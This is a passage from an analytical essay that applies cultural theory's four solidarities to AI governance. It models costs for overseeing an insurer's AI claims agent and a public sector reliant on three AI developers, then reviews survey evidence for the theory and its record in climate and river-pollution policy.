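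The calculation overstates how well liability works, because it assumes that a successful claimant recovers the full £1,000 without much delay. Monahan (2026) points out in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that many Americans with insurance through an employer can't recover in full, because federal law severely limits their remedies. Lawsuits are also slow. Patients sued UnitedHealth over its nH Predict algorithm in November 2023. The case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information, but it was still unfinished nearly three years later, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

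#### Adding a duty to review

Hierarchists would also require a person to review every denial before it goes out. Suppose the agent denies one claim in five. A proper review still costs £40 in staff time, so reviewing only the denials costs £8 per claim on average. If reviewers catch two thirds of the mistakes, wrong denials fall back to 1% of claims.

This combination costs society the least. Its total is £20 per claim, made up of £2 for the agent, £8 for the review and £10 for the remaining harm. The total is £32 for the agent without review and £50 when people review everything.

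The insurer, however, counts only what it pays. The review prevents £20 of harm per claim. If claimants pursue one wrong denial in ten, the insurer spends £8 on review to save £2 in compensation, so it has a financial incentive to turn the review into a formality. If they pursue half, it spends £8 to save £10. It breaks even at 40%. So the egalitarian measure, which hardly affected the decision to delegate, largely determines whether the hierarchical one works.

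A ProPublica investigation shows how a required review can become a formality. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Company documents show that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

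Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and says AI does not power its process. The incentive is the same with or without AI. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. In Perri 6's terms, the patients received an account of the decision, in a letter with a doctor's signature, but nobody had taken responsibility for it in any serious sense.

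#### Adding random audits

An auditor could pick 400 of the insurer's denials at random each year and have independent reviewers decide them again. About 60 of the 400 will be wrong if the insurer's own review is a formality, but only about 22 if it is genuine, so the auditor can easily tell the difference. At £40 each, the new reviews would cost £16,000, very little for an insurer that handles a million claims a year.

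If only one wrong denial in ten is pursued, that insurer saves £6 million a year by making its review a formality. An auditor who comes once every four years on average would have to fine it more than £24 million to make this unprofitable. If half are pursued, the insurer would lose £2 million a year by skimping on review, so the auditor would hardly need to deter it.

The measures also supply each other with evidence. The audit finds wrong denials that nobody complained about, which the claimants' body could otherwise miss. The review duty gives claimants a named person and a written reason to appeal against. Liability makes the insurer pay for the wrong denials that the other measures uncover. A claimants' body with its own funding can complain publicly if the auditor becomes too friendly with insurers.

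Audits also help fatalists. If the insurer had to pay every claim the auditor found it had wrongly denied, and reopen similar cases, people would get their money without first having to believe that appealing was worthwhile. A settlement reported by KFF is a partial precedent. The US Department of Labor accused a large plan administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk, and the settlement created a fund to compensate enrollees.

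Someone also has to define what counts as a wrong denial. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, partly because he had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test found one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor ruled that it had been necessary. An auditor who checked the original denial against Cigna's own list might have called it correct. On Mushkani's view of pluralism, claimants should help write the audit's standard, and the auditor should publish the cases on which its reviewers disagreed.

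#### What still has no price

None of these measures puts a price on lost influence. With all of them in place, each claim costs society £20, compared with £50 when people reviewed every claim. Anyone who still wants people to review every claim must believe that human involvement is worth more than £30 per claim, beyond its effect on errors. No court or audit could determine what that involvement is worth. Its value would also rise as more insurers automate, because the first to do so changes little, while the last removes the only remaining people who know how to decide a claim.

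*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could go wrong. Institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it. People then lose the skills they would need to contest decisions, and eventually the loss becomes irreversible. Given the figures above, each of these steps would be reasonable for the insurer.

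The regulator could still secure some human involvement without pricing it, by requiring people to decide a random 5% of claims from start to finish. This would add about £1.50 to the average cost of a claim, keep some reviewers in practice and give the auditor a human error rate for comparison. The 5% figure is arbitrary, as individualists will object, so the parties would have to bargain over it.

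### Concentration: three developers supply the state

In another invented case, three AI developers receive 90% of what a country's public agencies spend on AI, and the largest receives half. Their models help to assess taxes, award benefits and prepare court decisions. Ministers who want to regulate the largest developer know that they can't pay benefits without it. If a benefits office wrongly refuses someone, the tribunal that hears the appeal may also rely on the same model and repeat the error.

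The government could respond by building one system of its own. Kulveit and colleagues would probably see this as shifting the burden again, since the developers' power would pass to whoever controlled the state.

Hierarchists would bar any developer from receiving more than 25% of the agencies' spending on AI, and bar any agency from using the same model as the body that hears appeals against its decisions. The procurement office would have to identify the model behind each product, because a dozen resellers could offer the same one under different names. The three developers could keep at most 75% of the spending between them, so smaller suppliers would have to take on the rest unless agencies went back to using people. The spending limit will be very hard to enforce if the agencies' records and instructions work only with their present supplier.

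Portability, the individualist measure, deals with that. Every agency would have to be able to move its records, instructions and test cases to another supplier within 90 days, and to practise the move each year with part of its work. Newcomers could then compete for contracts. Without the procurement limit, though, easy switching might make matters worse, because all agencies could move to whichever model was best that year.

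Egalitarians would want the public to be able to block AI contracts. A panel chosen by lottery from the people who use an agency's services could block a new or renewed contract for six months. The agency would have to answer the panel's objections in public, and the legislature could lift the block in a recorded vote. Only the panel would consider whether the agency should use AI for the job at all. The procurement limit and the portability rule would still allow AI systems from five competing suppliers to make every benefits decision in the country.

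But the panel can block a contract only if the benefits office is able to switch suppliers. If the office can't operate without its present supplier, stopping the contract would mean stopping the benefits, which the panel will never do. Once the office has practised switching, the panel can credibly threaten to block the contract.

| Solidarity | Gains | Concedes | Can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | An official limit on each developer's share | Lay people can delay what experts have approved | Suppliers that exceed the limit or fail security tests |
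| Individualism | Contracts that newcomers can win | The best supplier can't take the whole market | Contracts that lock an agency in, which rivals can challenge in court |
| Egalitarianism | A say in whether an agency delegates at all | Delegation goes ahead if the panel doesn't object or the legislature overrides it | New and renewed contracts, for six months |
| Fatalism | Services that continue when a supplier leaves, and a seat on the panel for anyone the lottery picks | Nothing | Nothing, except through the panel |

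Cultural theory in its weaker form requires only that each side gets a hearing and a reply. The vetoes go further because a party that nobody can stop can easily reply to an objection without acting on it. Vetoes also cause delay. If each of the three active parties vetoed one contract in ten, independently of the others, about 27% of contracts would face at least one veto. To limit the delay, the panel's block expires, and rivals and officials would need specific grounds for theirs.

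Individualists might still reject this bargain because a benefits claimant wants the most accurate software available, whoever makes it. Their objection is strongest when one model is far better than the rest. The procurement office could then let an agency exceed the limit for a fixed period if the agency published its test results and the panel agreed. This would answer the objection while otherwise keeping the limit in place, but such exceptions tend to multiply.

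### How the package could decay

The insurance measures could all remain law and still fail. Suppose that after a few years the government cuts the levy, and the claimants' body can then help people to pursue only one wrong denial in ten. Proper review again costs the insurer £8 and saves it £2, so reviewers come under pressure to work faster, until they are clicking through cases without properly reviewing them. The auditor notices and imposes a fine, but large insurers can easily absorb state fines, as Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* observes. The next government sees little point in an audit that changes nothing and stops paying for it.

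Parts of this have already happened in the United States. HealthCare.gov insurers have reported their denials since 2015, but KFF finds that the federal government has not used the data to oversee them. Law professor Daniel Schwarcz says in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state bills and laws he has seen require a person to sign off on AI's proposals without specifying what that means. He says that people tend to approve whatever the computer suggests over time.

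Iowa's law, in force since July 2026, is somewhat better. According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, it bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for refusing to authorise treatment in advance, and requires denials to explain in writing which criteria the reviewer relied on. A reviewer in a hurry could still let software write the explanation. State rules also do not apply to employers' self-funded health plans, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs.

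A package can also lose important parts when officials copy it. The officials whom Gaikwad and colleagues studied looked to other states and existing templates for solutions, and reused procedures they already had. This is sensible for a small office with a new problem. But an official who copies the insurance measures will probably keep the review duty, which costs the state almost nothing, and leave out the claimants' body, which needs money and will provoke opposition. The same officials regarded AI adoption as hard to stop whatever the state did. This is fatalism, and rule-makers who hold this view are unlikely to give anyone a right to block something they consider inevitable.

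Insurers would have a reason to encourage the decay, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect with any costly restriction. The insurer in the example pays about £16.50 per claim when the measures work, including compensation and the cost of the 5% rule, and would pay £5 if they all decayed. On a million claims a year, it would save about £11.5 million, enough to fund a lot of lobbying.

One way to resist this is to make the insurer's permission to use the agent depend on the rest of the package. The permission would lapse unless the auditor had published its results that year and the claimants' body had kept its funding. If it lapsed, the insurer would have to return to human review at about £45 per claim, including compensation, so it would want the other measures to survive. This applies Perri 6's revocable mandate to the company instead of the machine. But by then the insurer would have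 only about a quarter of its old reviewers. Hiring enough people for full human review would take months, and a minister facing a pile of unpaid claims might well extend the permission anyway.

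## Are there really four solidarities, and can they be measured?

The combined policies for the insurer and the benefits office made room for all four solidarities because cultural theorists hold that only these four ways of organising can last. If that number is wrong, the designers either planned for a solidarity that doesn't exist or left some out. Critics have questioned the number on logical grounds, and since about 1990 researchers have looked for the four types in questionnaire answers.

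### Why two scales should give exactly four types

Grid and group are matters of degree. A workplace can have few rules or many, and its members can be slightly or wholly committed to it. Adding a "middle" value to each scale would give nine types instead of four, an objection Thompson and Verweij concede in a note is "quite reasonable". They compare the solidarities to knots. Moving a reef knot along a scale can't turn it into a granny knot. If the solidarities also differ in kind, two sliding scales cannot be what separates them.

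They think the best answer is a 1980 paper by Manfred Schmutzer and Wyllis Bandler, who replaced the scales with two either-or properties. Relations between people are open or closed, and weakly or strongly connected. Schmutzer and Bandler wrote the possible ways of organising as a matrix of transactions and found only four solutions, which match the four solidarities.

This answers the complaint about sliding scales, because an either-or property has no middle. But two properties with two values each allow at most four combinations, and a third such property would allow up to eight. A matrix can't establish whether these two properties are the ones that matter in social life, because that depends on facts about people.

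Thompson and Verweij also point out that many other scholars have arrived at similar lists. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people respond to decline with exit, voice or loyalty, and Karl Polanyi divided economic life into markets, redistribution and reciprocity. Several sociologists have added some form of community to Max Weber's pair of market and bureaucracy. This agreement suggests that there are only a few basic forms. But most of these lists have three entries, and Thompson and Verweij say that the one cultural theory adds is usually fatalism. The agreement is therefore better evidence for hierarchy, individualism and egalitarianism than for the claim that there are four forms.

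Some cultural theorists call the claim that no other way of life can last the "impossibility theorem". The Yale law professor Kahan writes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that, to his knowledge, nobody has tested it. Even Mary Douglas sometimes treated grid and group as continuous, with room for any number of coherent ways of life between the corners. Kahan suggests that both views could be right, because there may be only a few lasting ways of organising, to which individuals are attached in varying degrees. In that case, finding people scattered across the grid and group dimensions would neither refute nor support the theory.

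### The hermit and the fatalist

The 1990 book *Cultural Theory* lists five ways of life. The fifth belongs to the hermit, who withdraws from relationships in which people control one another. Cultural theorists disagree about whether the hermit exists and where on the map to put him, and most work with four.

Cultural theorists keep fatalists, who take no part in public argument, so the hermit's absence from it is not enough reason to leave him out of policy. His demands could also differ from everyone else's. One inference for AI is that he would want to be able to live without it, for instance by dealing with a bank clerk or filling in a paper form. Safe limits, more competitors or a seat on a citizens' panel would not give him that.

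Fatalism is in more doubt. Kahan says he has never understood why strict roles and weak groups should produce it, and he thinks it looks more like a personality trait than a way of life. His example of someone with strict roles and weak groups is the cowboy from the Marlboro cigarette adverts, who resents outside interference but runs his ranch by strict ranks. The cowboy is confident and active, and he worries about some dangers and dismisses others. Kahan adds that Wildavsky, too, left fatalism out of his writing on risk.

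The disagreement may be partly about what to measure. Kahan asks people which social arrangements they approve of, whereas Douglas described the constraints people live under, which they may not approve of. The rancher might fit Kahan's account, while his lowest-paid ranch hand, who takes orders and has nobody to turn to, fits Douglas's. If so, a survey of approval would be a poor way to find fatalists. This matters for gradual disempowerment because the people most at risk could be those whose situation has changed but whose stated values haven't.

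### Explaining beliefs by their usefulness

In 1996 the anthropologist Åsa Boholm criticised cultural theory for its functionalism. A functionalist explains a belief by what it does for the group. On this account, members of an egalitarian commune fear hidden dangers in industrial products because the fear keeps the commune together.

A group's need for a belief doesn't give anyone a reason to hold it, so the explanation needs a further step. Many communes would have benefited from beliefs their members never held, and fell apart. Perhaps communes form with all sorts of beliefs and only the fearful communes last, or perhaps founders spread the fear deliberately.

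Kahan says that Douglas and Wildavsky knew about the objection and developed ingenious replies, but he prefers to avoid functionalism altogether. His approach, which he calls cultural cognition, starts from individuals who pursue their own ends and uses psychology to explain how they judge risks. Group patterns emerge from what many individuals do. This is easier to defend, but it locates culture in people's minds rather than in institutions, a change Douglas never endorsed.

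Measuring the solidarities also risks circularity. If a researcher identifies egalitarians by their distrust of industry, egalitarianism cannot then explain that distrust. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how people organise separately from what they believe. They could record how often members of a group meet, how hard it is to join and who may give orders to whom, and only then ask members for their views on nuclear power. Jonathan Gross and Steve Rayner set out to measure grid and group in their 1985 book *Measuring Culture*, but most later surveys have asked only about beliefs and attitudes.

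### What would count against the theory

Thompson and Verweij's claim that social life is fractal makes it hard to imagine an observation that would contradict cultural theory. If a company behaves like a market one year and an army the next, a cultural theorist can say that its mixture of solidarities has changed.

*How to Test Cultural Theory* (Verweij, Luan and Nowacki 2011) makes the theory easier to test by dividing it into nine hypotheses. These include the hypotheses that only four ways of organising are viable, that each comes with matching beliefs about nature, risk and fairness, and that none can exist in a pure form because each undermines itself. A fifth way of organising that lasted for generations would refute the first of these, and a long-lived hierarchy with no competition or equality would refute the third.

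By their count, though, researchers had given serious attention to only three of the nine claims. Surveys had mainly tested the link between beliefs and attitudes, and case studies had tested two claims about which policies succeed. The claim that there are only four ways of organising was among the six that had received little attention. It could in principle be shown to be wrong, but hardly anyone has set up a study that could do so.

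### What surveys with Dake's scales have found

Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, built the first survey scales from two opinion polls of people in San Francisco and Oakland. The polls weren't designed to test cultural theory, so he chose questions that seemed to fit. For individualism he used statements such as "The 'welfare state' tends to destroy individual initiative", and for hierarchy "I'm for my country, right or wrong". He later added a set for fatalism, including "Cooperating with others rarely works". Adding up a person's answers within each set gives a separate score for each solidarity.

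Some of Dake's statements are close to what the scales are meant to predict. His egalitarian set includes the view that technological growth is hindering sharing and brotherhood. People who agree with that are likely to worry about new technologies, but we would learn little from that correlation about how they organise.

A good scale also needs statements that people tend to answer consistently. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is a common minimum. In its standardised form, if a scale has *k* statements whose answers have an average correlation of *r*,

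alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Five statements with an average correlation of 0.2 give an alpha of 0.56, and it would take about ten such statements to reach 0.7.

Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998) got similar results in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*. They interviewed 1,022 French adults, using five of Dake's statements for each solidarity, and asked about 20 risks, including nuclear power, AIDS and city crime. The alphas ran from 0.44 for egalitarianism to 0.60 for hierarchy. People who scored high on hierarchy also tended to score high on individualism (a correlation of 0.49), although cultural theorists regard the two as rivals. Dake intended the statement that people should be rewarded according to their position in society for hierarchists, but it correlated more strongly with the individualist statements than with the other hierarchist ones.

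The four scales together explained at most 6.3% of the variance, or differences, in people's answers about how much any one risk endangered them. Sex, age, class and similar facts did only slightly better, at 7.8%. The strongest single correlation was 0.20, between hierarchy and fear of terrorism. Unreliable scales make correlations look weaker than they are, but correcting for this (by dividing by the square root of alpha) raises the figure only to about 0.26. Hierarchy would then explain about 7% of the variance in fear of terrorism instead of 4%.

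The pattern was closer to what cultural theorists expect. Egalitarians worried more about industrial risks such as chemical waste, while hierarchists worried about terrorism and crime, which threaten public order. Individualism predicted almost nothing. Fatalists were more likely to think that nobody told them the truth about several of the risks, and that the organisations running and regulating nuclear power were incompetent.

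The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reached a similar figure for the theory as a whole. According to *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, cultural theory explains only about 5% of the variance in perceived risk. Its main rival, the psychometric approach, explains about 20% using properties of the hazard itself, such as how dreadful or unfamiliar it seems. Sjöberg finds that unimpressive too. The comparison is a little unfair to cultural theory, because judging a hazard dreadful is already close to judging it risky, while a view about social rank is much further from a judgement of risk.

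For *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions* (1998), Marris, Langford and O'Riordan gave a questionnaire to 129 residents of Norwich, in England. They found very low correlations between solidarities and risk perceptions, in roughly the predicted pattern. They could assign only 32% of the residents clearly to one solidarity, and the rest favoured several at once or none. They concluded that the four solidarities are probably best understood as extreme views, and left open whether there are only four. The sample was small, but the result counts against dividing the public into four camps.

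Pooling many studies gives a steadier estimate. Xue, Hine and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions*, combined 67 results from 15,660 respondents. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variance that the solidarity explains on its own:

| Solidarity | Correlation with seeing more environmental risk | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | 0.25 | 6.3% |
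| Hierarchy | −0.18 | 3.2% |
| Individualism | −0.17 | 2.9% |
| Fatalism | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.1% |

If egalitarianism and worry about the environment both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that about 58% of the more egalitarian half of a population will be in the more worried half, compared with 42% of the less egalitarian half. That is useful to someone planning a consultation with thousands of people, but they can tell very little from it about any one of them. The effects also varied with the hazard, the questionnaire and the country.

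### Kahan's two axes

Dake's separate scales allow one person to score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. Kahan objects that the theory then makes no definite prediction about which risks that person will fear. He and his colleagues replaced the four scales with two, which together place each respondent at a single point. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and stands for grid, and the other runs from individualism to communitarianism and stands for group.

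The new scales are more consistent. The short versions have only six statements each, and their alphas in American samples are 0.76 and 0.84. By the formula above, these alphas imply average correlations between statements of about 0.35 and 0.47, so Kahan's team found better statements rather than just adding more.

Unfortunately, the revision also gives familiar words new meanings:

| Position | Solidarity in cultural theory | Kahan's name |
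|---|---|---|
| High grid, high group | Hierarchy | Hierarchical communitarianism |
| Low grid, low group | Individualism | Egalitarian individualism |
| Low grid, high group | Egalitarianism | Egalitarian communitarianism |
| High grid, low group | Fatalism | Hierarchical individualism |

On Kahan's scales, anyone who dislikes rank counts as an "egalitarian". That includes the free-trading individualist of the original theory, who belongs to no close group.

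Mary Douglas told Kahan's team that their survey statements felt American. Several are about race, welfare cheats or the women's movement. Kahan accepts this and suspects that a direct translation would work badly elsewhere. He argues that the same underlying attitudes could still be measured everywhere, as long as researchers write new statements for each country.

Comparisons of the two approaches have not shown either to be clearly better. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020) found that statements from both fitted their intended structure poorly and predicted risk judgements only modestly, though somewhat better among people who knew more about politics. The fatalist statements grouped with Kahan's communitarian ones, although the theory places fatalists at the opposite end of the group scale. In *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other* (2020),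 Johnson and Swedlow report that the cultural theory statements distinguished individualists from hierarchists better and explained more of the variance in judged risk after allowing for demographic differences. Neither set was consistently better at predicting the direction of the effects.

The best survey evidence for four solidarities comes from China. Xue, Hine and colleagues, in *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, gave statements from both Dake and Kahan to 515 residents of Beijing and found that four dimensions described the answers best. Brenot and colleagues also found four in France. But the number of dimensions depends on which statements researchers include, and Dake wrote his in four sets. Each respondent also has a score on all four dimensions, so finding four dimensions of opinion doesn't show that there are four kinds of person, let alone four ways of organising.

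### The case against testing the theory with surveys

Verweij, Luan and Nowacki think the low figures "need not be a cause for great concern", because surveys of this kind are an unfair test. Fatalists may refuse to answer or answer carelessly. And if people change solidarity with the setting, their answers will depend on where they fill in the questionnaire. *Cultural Theory's Contributions to Risk Analysis* (Johnson and Swedlow, 2021) likewise describes cultural theory as an institutional approach, unlike the psychological work that dominated risk research when the theory arrived.

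The meaning of a statement also depends on where and when people read it. One of Dake's hierarchical statements is that past customs should be preserved for future generations. Verweij, Luan and Nowacki point out that in a country with a long tradition of low taxes and small government, individualists would agree with it and hierarchists might not.

These criticisms of the questionnaires are reasonable, but the point about settings makes lasting disputes harder to explain. Rayner wrote that people "flit like butterflies from context to context", changing their arguments as they go. Kahan replies that *Risk and Culture* was about lasting disputes between groups of people. If views depended only on the setting, there would be no stable climate sceptics or nuclear protesters to explain. Cultural theorists who cite survey correlations as support also can't consistently dismiss surveys when the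 correlations are weak.

Kahan describes an experiment that could settle the matter. Researchers would place people at random in nuclear power stations, universities and trading floors, then see whether their views on subjects such as climate change and gun ownership shifted to match their workplace. The placement has to be random because people otherwise choose workplaces that suit them. Kahan doubts their views would change much, and he knew of nobody who had tried the experiment. In a weaker version that might be practical now, a company could assign new staff at random to teams with strict ranks or teams with equal votes, and ask them before and after which decisions they would leave to an AI system.

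Verweij, Luan and Nowacki propose several tests. In the most promising, researchers interview people in a particular workplace and use the interviews to write the survey. Dave Ingram, who works in risk insurance, did this with insurance executives and had them answer in their offices during the working day, to keep the setting constant. Verweij, Luan and Nowacki also suggest watching small groups at work to see whether the four ways of organising and arguing emerge without prompting. The social psychologist Robert Bales spent decades developing methods for recording such behaviour. He classified it as friendly or unfriendly and as accepting or rejecting authority, two dimensions that are close to group and grid. He also used a third dimension, dominance, which cultural theorists leave out.

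They also suggest studying many cases at once and a few in depth, scanning brains, and building computer simulations. In one simulation, companies choose among four strategies taken from cultural theory, and the model produces booms and busts like those of real markets. This shows that the four could keep replacing one another indefinitely. It can't show that there are only four, because the programmers chose that number in advance.

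### Values and attitudes to AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) applied part of this method to AI. It surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had recently taken a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech, in April and May 2021. Most of the students already worked in technical jobs. Respondents said whether AI should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether the government should regulate it. The questions covered AI in general and six uses, including policing, medical diagnosis and weapons.

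O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured individualism and egalitarianism, using four of Kahan's statements for each. They also measured general risk aversion and scepticism about technology, neither of which is a solidarity. They didn't measure hierarchy or fatalism as separate values, so their survey can't show whether there are four solidarities.

Among the public, individualists were more willing to see AI used, as they are with many other technologies, and sceptics about technology were less willing. Egalitarians, like individualists, were more supportive. This was unexpected, because egalitarians had tended to be wary of new technologies in earlier research, and cultural theorists would expect the same here. Egalitarian members of the public even leaned towards supporting AI weapons, while egalitarian students leaned against them.

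O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies, for example by judging everyone by the same rules. Vocabulary may also matter, because these scales count someone who dislikes rank but belongs to no close group as egalitarian, while cultural theorists would call that person an individualist. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked at each value separately, not in combination, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a government shouldn't assume that people who care about equality will oppose AI.

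Support for using AI depended heavily on whether people thought that they or society would benefit. Support for governing it depended on broader views about regulation, such as political orientation and individualism, rather than on expected benefits. Older and more conservative people were warier of AI but also less keen on government regulation. City dwellers and people with higher incomes expected more benefit for themselves but also wanted more regulation.

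This fits one of cultural theory's more useful claims, that people can share a worry and still trust different remedies. It also agrees with Brenot and colleagues' judgement that Dake's scales predict people's policy preferences much better than their ratings of risk. A campaign that convinced more people that AI was dangerous might therefore do little to increase support for a regulator.

The figures look stronger than those for environmental risks. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues let the four values affect attitudes directly, their model explained 20% of the variance in support for government regulation, up from 8%. For careful management the figure rose from 9% to 24%. But the model included scepticism about technology, which they measured partly by asking whether technology had become "dangerous and unmanageable". It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the two values that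 belong to cultural theory.

The survey also took place before ChatGPT appeared, when many respondents had probably never knowingly had a conversation with an AI system. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues expected public attitudes to change as people learned more. Their results are better evidence that people's values are connected to their attitudes to AI than evidence of which values go with which attitudes now.

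### A checklist without the claim of exactly four

Someone drafting an AI law can use the four solidarities as a list of objections to look for, without believing that there are exactly four. She would ask what would seem missing to a person who trusts experts, one who trusts competition, one who wants everyone affected to have a say, and one who expects nothing to change. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of the theory's use in risk research, reaches a similarly modest conclusion, that the theory is still valuable but needs a different role now that public deliberation matters more in decisions about risk.

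If the number four is wrong, the list may leave someone out. The drafter would also need to ask who would still object after hearing the replies to the first four. Suppose a religious community opposes AI companions because it believes people owe it to each other to comfort the lonely. A cultural theorist might classify this objection as hierarchical, since it appeals to tradition and duty. An official who accepted that label might offer expert safety checks, which would not address the community's objection. Putting an objection in the wrong category could be worse than having no category for it.

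The survey results are also a reason to use the four solidarities to classify arguments rather than people. If only about a third of respondents clearly fit one solidarity, a panel with one official hierarchist, one individualist and one egalitarian would require most of its members to defend a view they don't hold. It would be better to collect the objections first and then find people who hold them. The objections should be worded the way people in the country concerned would put them, because the questionnaires seem to work poorly when reused in other countries.

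It is much easier to test whether the list helps than to test the impossibility theorem. A government could give a draft AI rule to twenty small teams of officials and ask them to predict the objections. Ten teams would use the four solidarities, and ten would have the same amount of time but no list. People affected by the rule would then say what each team had missed. Other teams could try lists of three or six. If the teams with no list did just as well, officials could stop using one.

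## Do clumsy solutions have a better record?

Cultural theorists say that clumsy policies, which respond to every solidarity, solve problems better and last longer than others. Most of the evidence comes from environmental policy, and supporters of the theory gathered nearly all of it. Even if clumsy policies worked no better than others, a list of four kinds of objection could be useful to officials.

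### Seven predictions about climate change

In *Clumsy solutions and climate change*, Verweij (2022) reviews three decades of work applying cultural theory to climate policy, divides it into seven predictions, and concludes that they have "stood the test of time".

| What cultural theorists expected | What has happened |
|---|---|
| People would hold a few basic views about how to deal with climate change | Surveys find such views, but many people mix them |
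| The Kyoto Protocol would fail | It took effect in 2005, without the United States |
| International emissions trading would be hard to establish | There is no global market, but the European Union has run one since 2005 |
| Renewable energy could compete with fossil fuels | Solar and wind are now often the cheapest new sources of electricity |
| This would take action by national governments | Governments subsidised both heavily |
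| A non-binding global treaty would be effective | The 2015 Paris Agreement relies on voluntary pledges, and global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015 |
| Governments would need to explore adaptation, carbon capture and geoengineering | Many plans include the first two, while geoengineering remains contentious |

Not all of these test whether clumsy policies work. The first is about whether the solidarities exist, and the last is closer to a recommendation than a prediction.

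The fourth and fifth items together are the best evidence on the list. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, China helped finance the factories, and competing manufacturers drove down the cost. This mix of public support and private competition is close to what cultural theorists recommended. The fall in cost doesn't prove that the subsidies, which many individualists had opposed, were necessary, because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

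The sixth is harder to accept. Verweij, Ney and Thompson (2022), in *Cultural Theory’s contributions to climate science*, point out that the Paris Agreement closely resembles the treaty they had argued for, though they don't claim to have influenced it. Others foresaw such a change without using cultural theory. Geden (2013), for example, described an emerging "bottom-up approach" that put progress in the largest economies ahead of global treaties. A treaty can also take the predicted form without being effective. *‘Incantatory’ governance*, a study of the Paris system, argues that it works largely through signals and narratives meant to align everyone's expectations about a low-carbon future. It may take decades to find out whether that is enough, and the United States has already left the agreement twice.

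### What happened to Kyoto

Cultural theorists have made the prediction about Kyoto in two forms. Governments adopted the protocol in 1997. Before it could take effect, at least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. By December 2003 there were 120 ratifications, according to Spiked's *Global warnings* (2003), but the industrialised countries among them accounted for only about 44% of the emissions. The United States, with 36%, had refused to ratify, so the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%.

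In June 2004 Thompson and Verweij wrote that the Kyoto Protocol had "finally collapsed" the previous December, when, they said, it became clear that Russia would go on opposing it. Russia's position was not clear then, and Spiked treated its decision as open in December 2003. Russia ratified the treaty in November 2004, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

The error matters because Thompson and Verweij used the collapse to illustrate their argument. They thought Kyoto had been "doomed from the beginning" because governments had ratified and implemented very few costly global treaties, if any. They could fairly reply that Kyoto cost Russia almost nothing, since Russian emissions had fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed. But that reply explains ratification by what a treaty costs each government, not by how many solidarities it satisfies.

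Once the treaty was in force, its critics had to argue that it was failing anyway. Verweij titled a 2006 chapter *Is the Kyoto Protocol Merely Irrelevant, or Positively Harmful*. Prins and Rayner, in *The Wrong Trousers*, argued that Kyoto was the wrong type of instrument and called for a radical rethink of climate policy. Verweij and colleagues (2022) describe the prediction in this second form, saying cultural theorists had argued that Kyoto was ineffective and should be replaced by a non-binding treaty, combined with domestic measures to make renewable energy cheaper than fossil fuels. They trace this argument back to 1997, so nobody invented it to cover the mistake about Russia, but they don't mention that mistake.

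The evidence on whether Kyoto was ineffective is mixed. All 36 countries that fully participated in its first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, nine of them by buying credits. But many of the reductions came from the end of communism or the financial crisis, and world emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. When Prins and Rayner declared Kyoto a failure, Crooked Timber's *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto* (2007) objected that nobody knew what would have happened without it, or if the United States had ratified it and made a serious effort. Polycarp, however, reports in *Undone* that weeks after Russia ratified, several important countries were resisting any future commitments. Some later refused targets for the second period.

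The fate of Kyoto confirms that a binding treaty without the largest emitters could do little by itself, but this was foreseeable without cultural theory. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the protocol, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that set targets for rich countries and none for poor ones. The one distinctive forecast that events could quickly test was wrong.

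### The Rhine and the Great Lakes

The clean-up of the Rhine is a better test because it can be compared with that of the Great Lakes. Verweij's *Why Is the River Rhine Cleaner than the Great Lakes* examined industrial pollution between 1970 and 1998, drawing on more than 100 interviews. The American side of the Great Lakes seemed to have most of the advantages. Its water laws were stricter and its treaties more ambitious. The commission the United States shared with Canada had about eight times the budget of its counterpart on the Rhine. Some 200 citizens' groups worked together under one umbrella organisation and could sue polluters.

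Yet companies in the Great Lakes states cut their toxic discharges by about 60% after 1988, while companies on the Rhine cut many pollutants by 80% to 90%. According to Verweij, the Rhine companies invested far more than the law required, whereas the American ones usually did only what it required. He attributes the difference to consensual politics on the Rhine and adversarial politics around the lakes.

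Egalitarians had much better access around the Great Lakes than on the Rhine. Activists sat on the Great Lakes commission's advisory boards and joined the American team as observers when governments renegotiated the treaty in 1987, while the Rhine commission didn't begin communicating with environmental groups until 1996. If clumsiness means that every voice is heard, the Great Lakes arrangement was clumsier, yet it did worse. The Rhine may have been clumsier if the term means that opponents respond to each other constructively. Someone who already knows the results can therefore pick whichever definition suits the theory.

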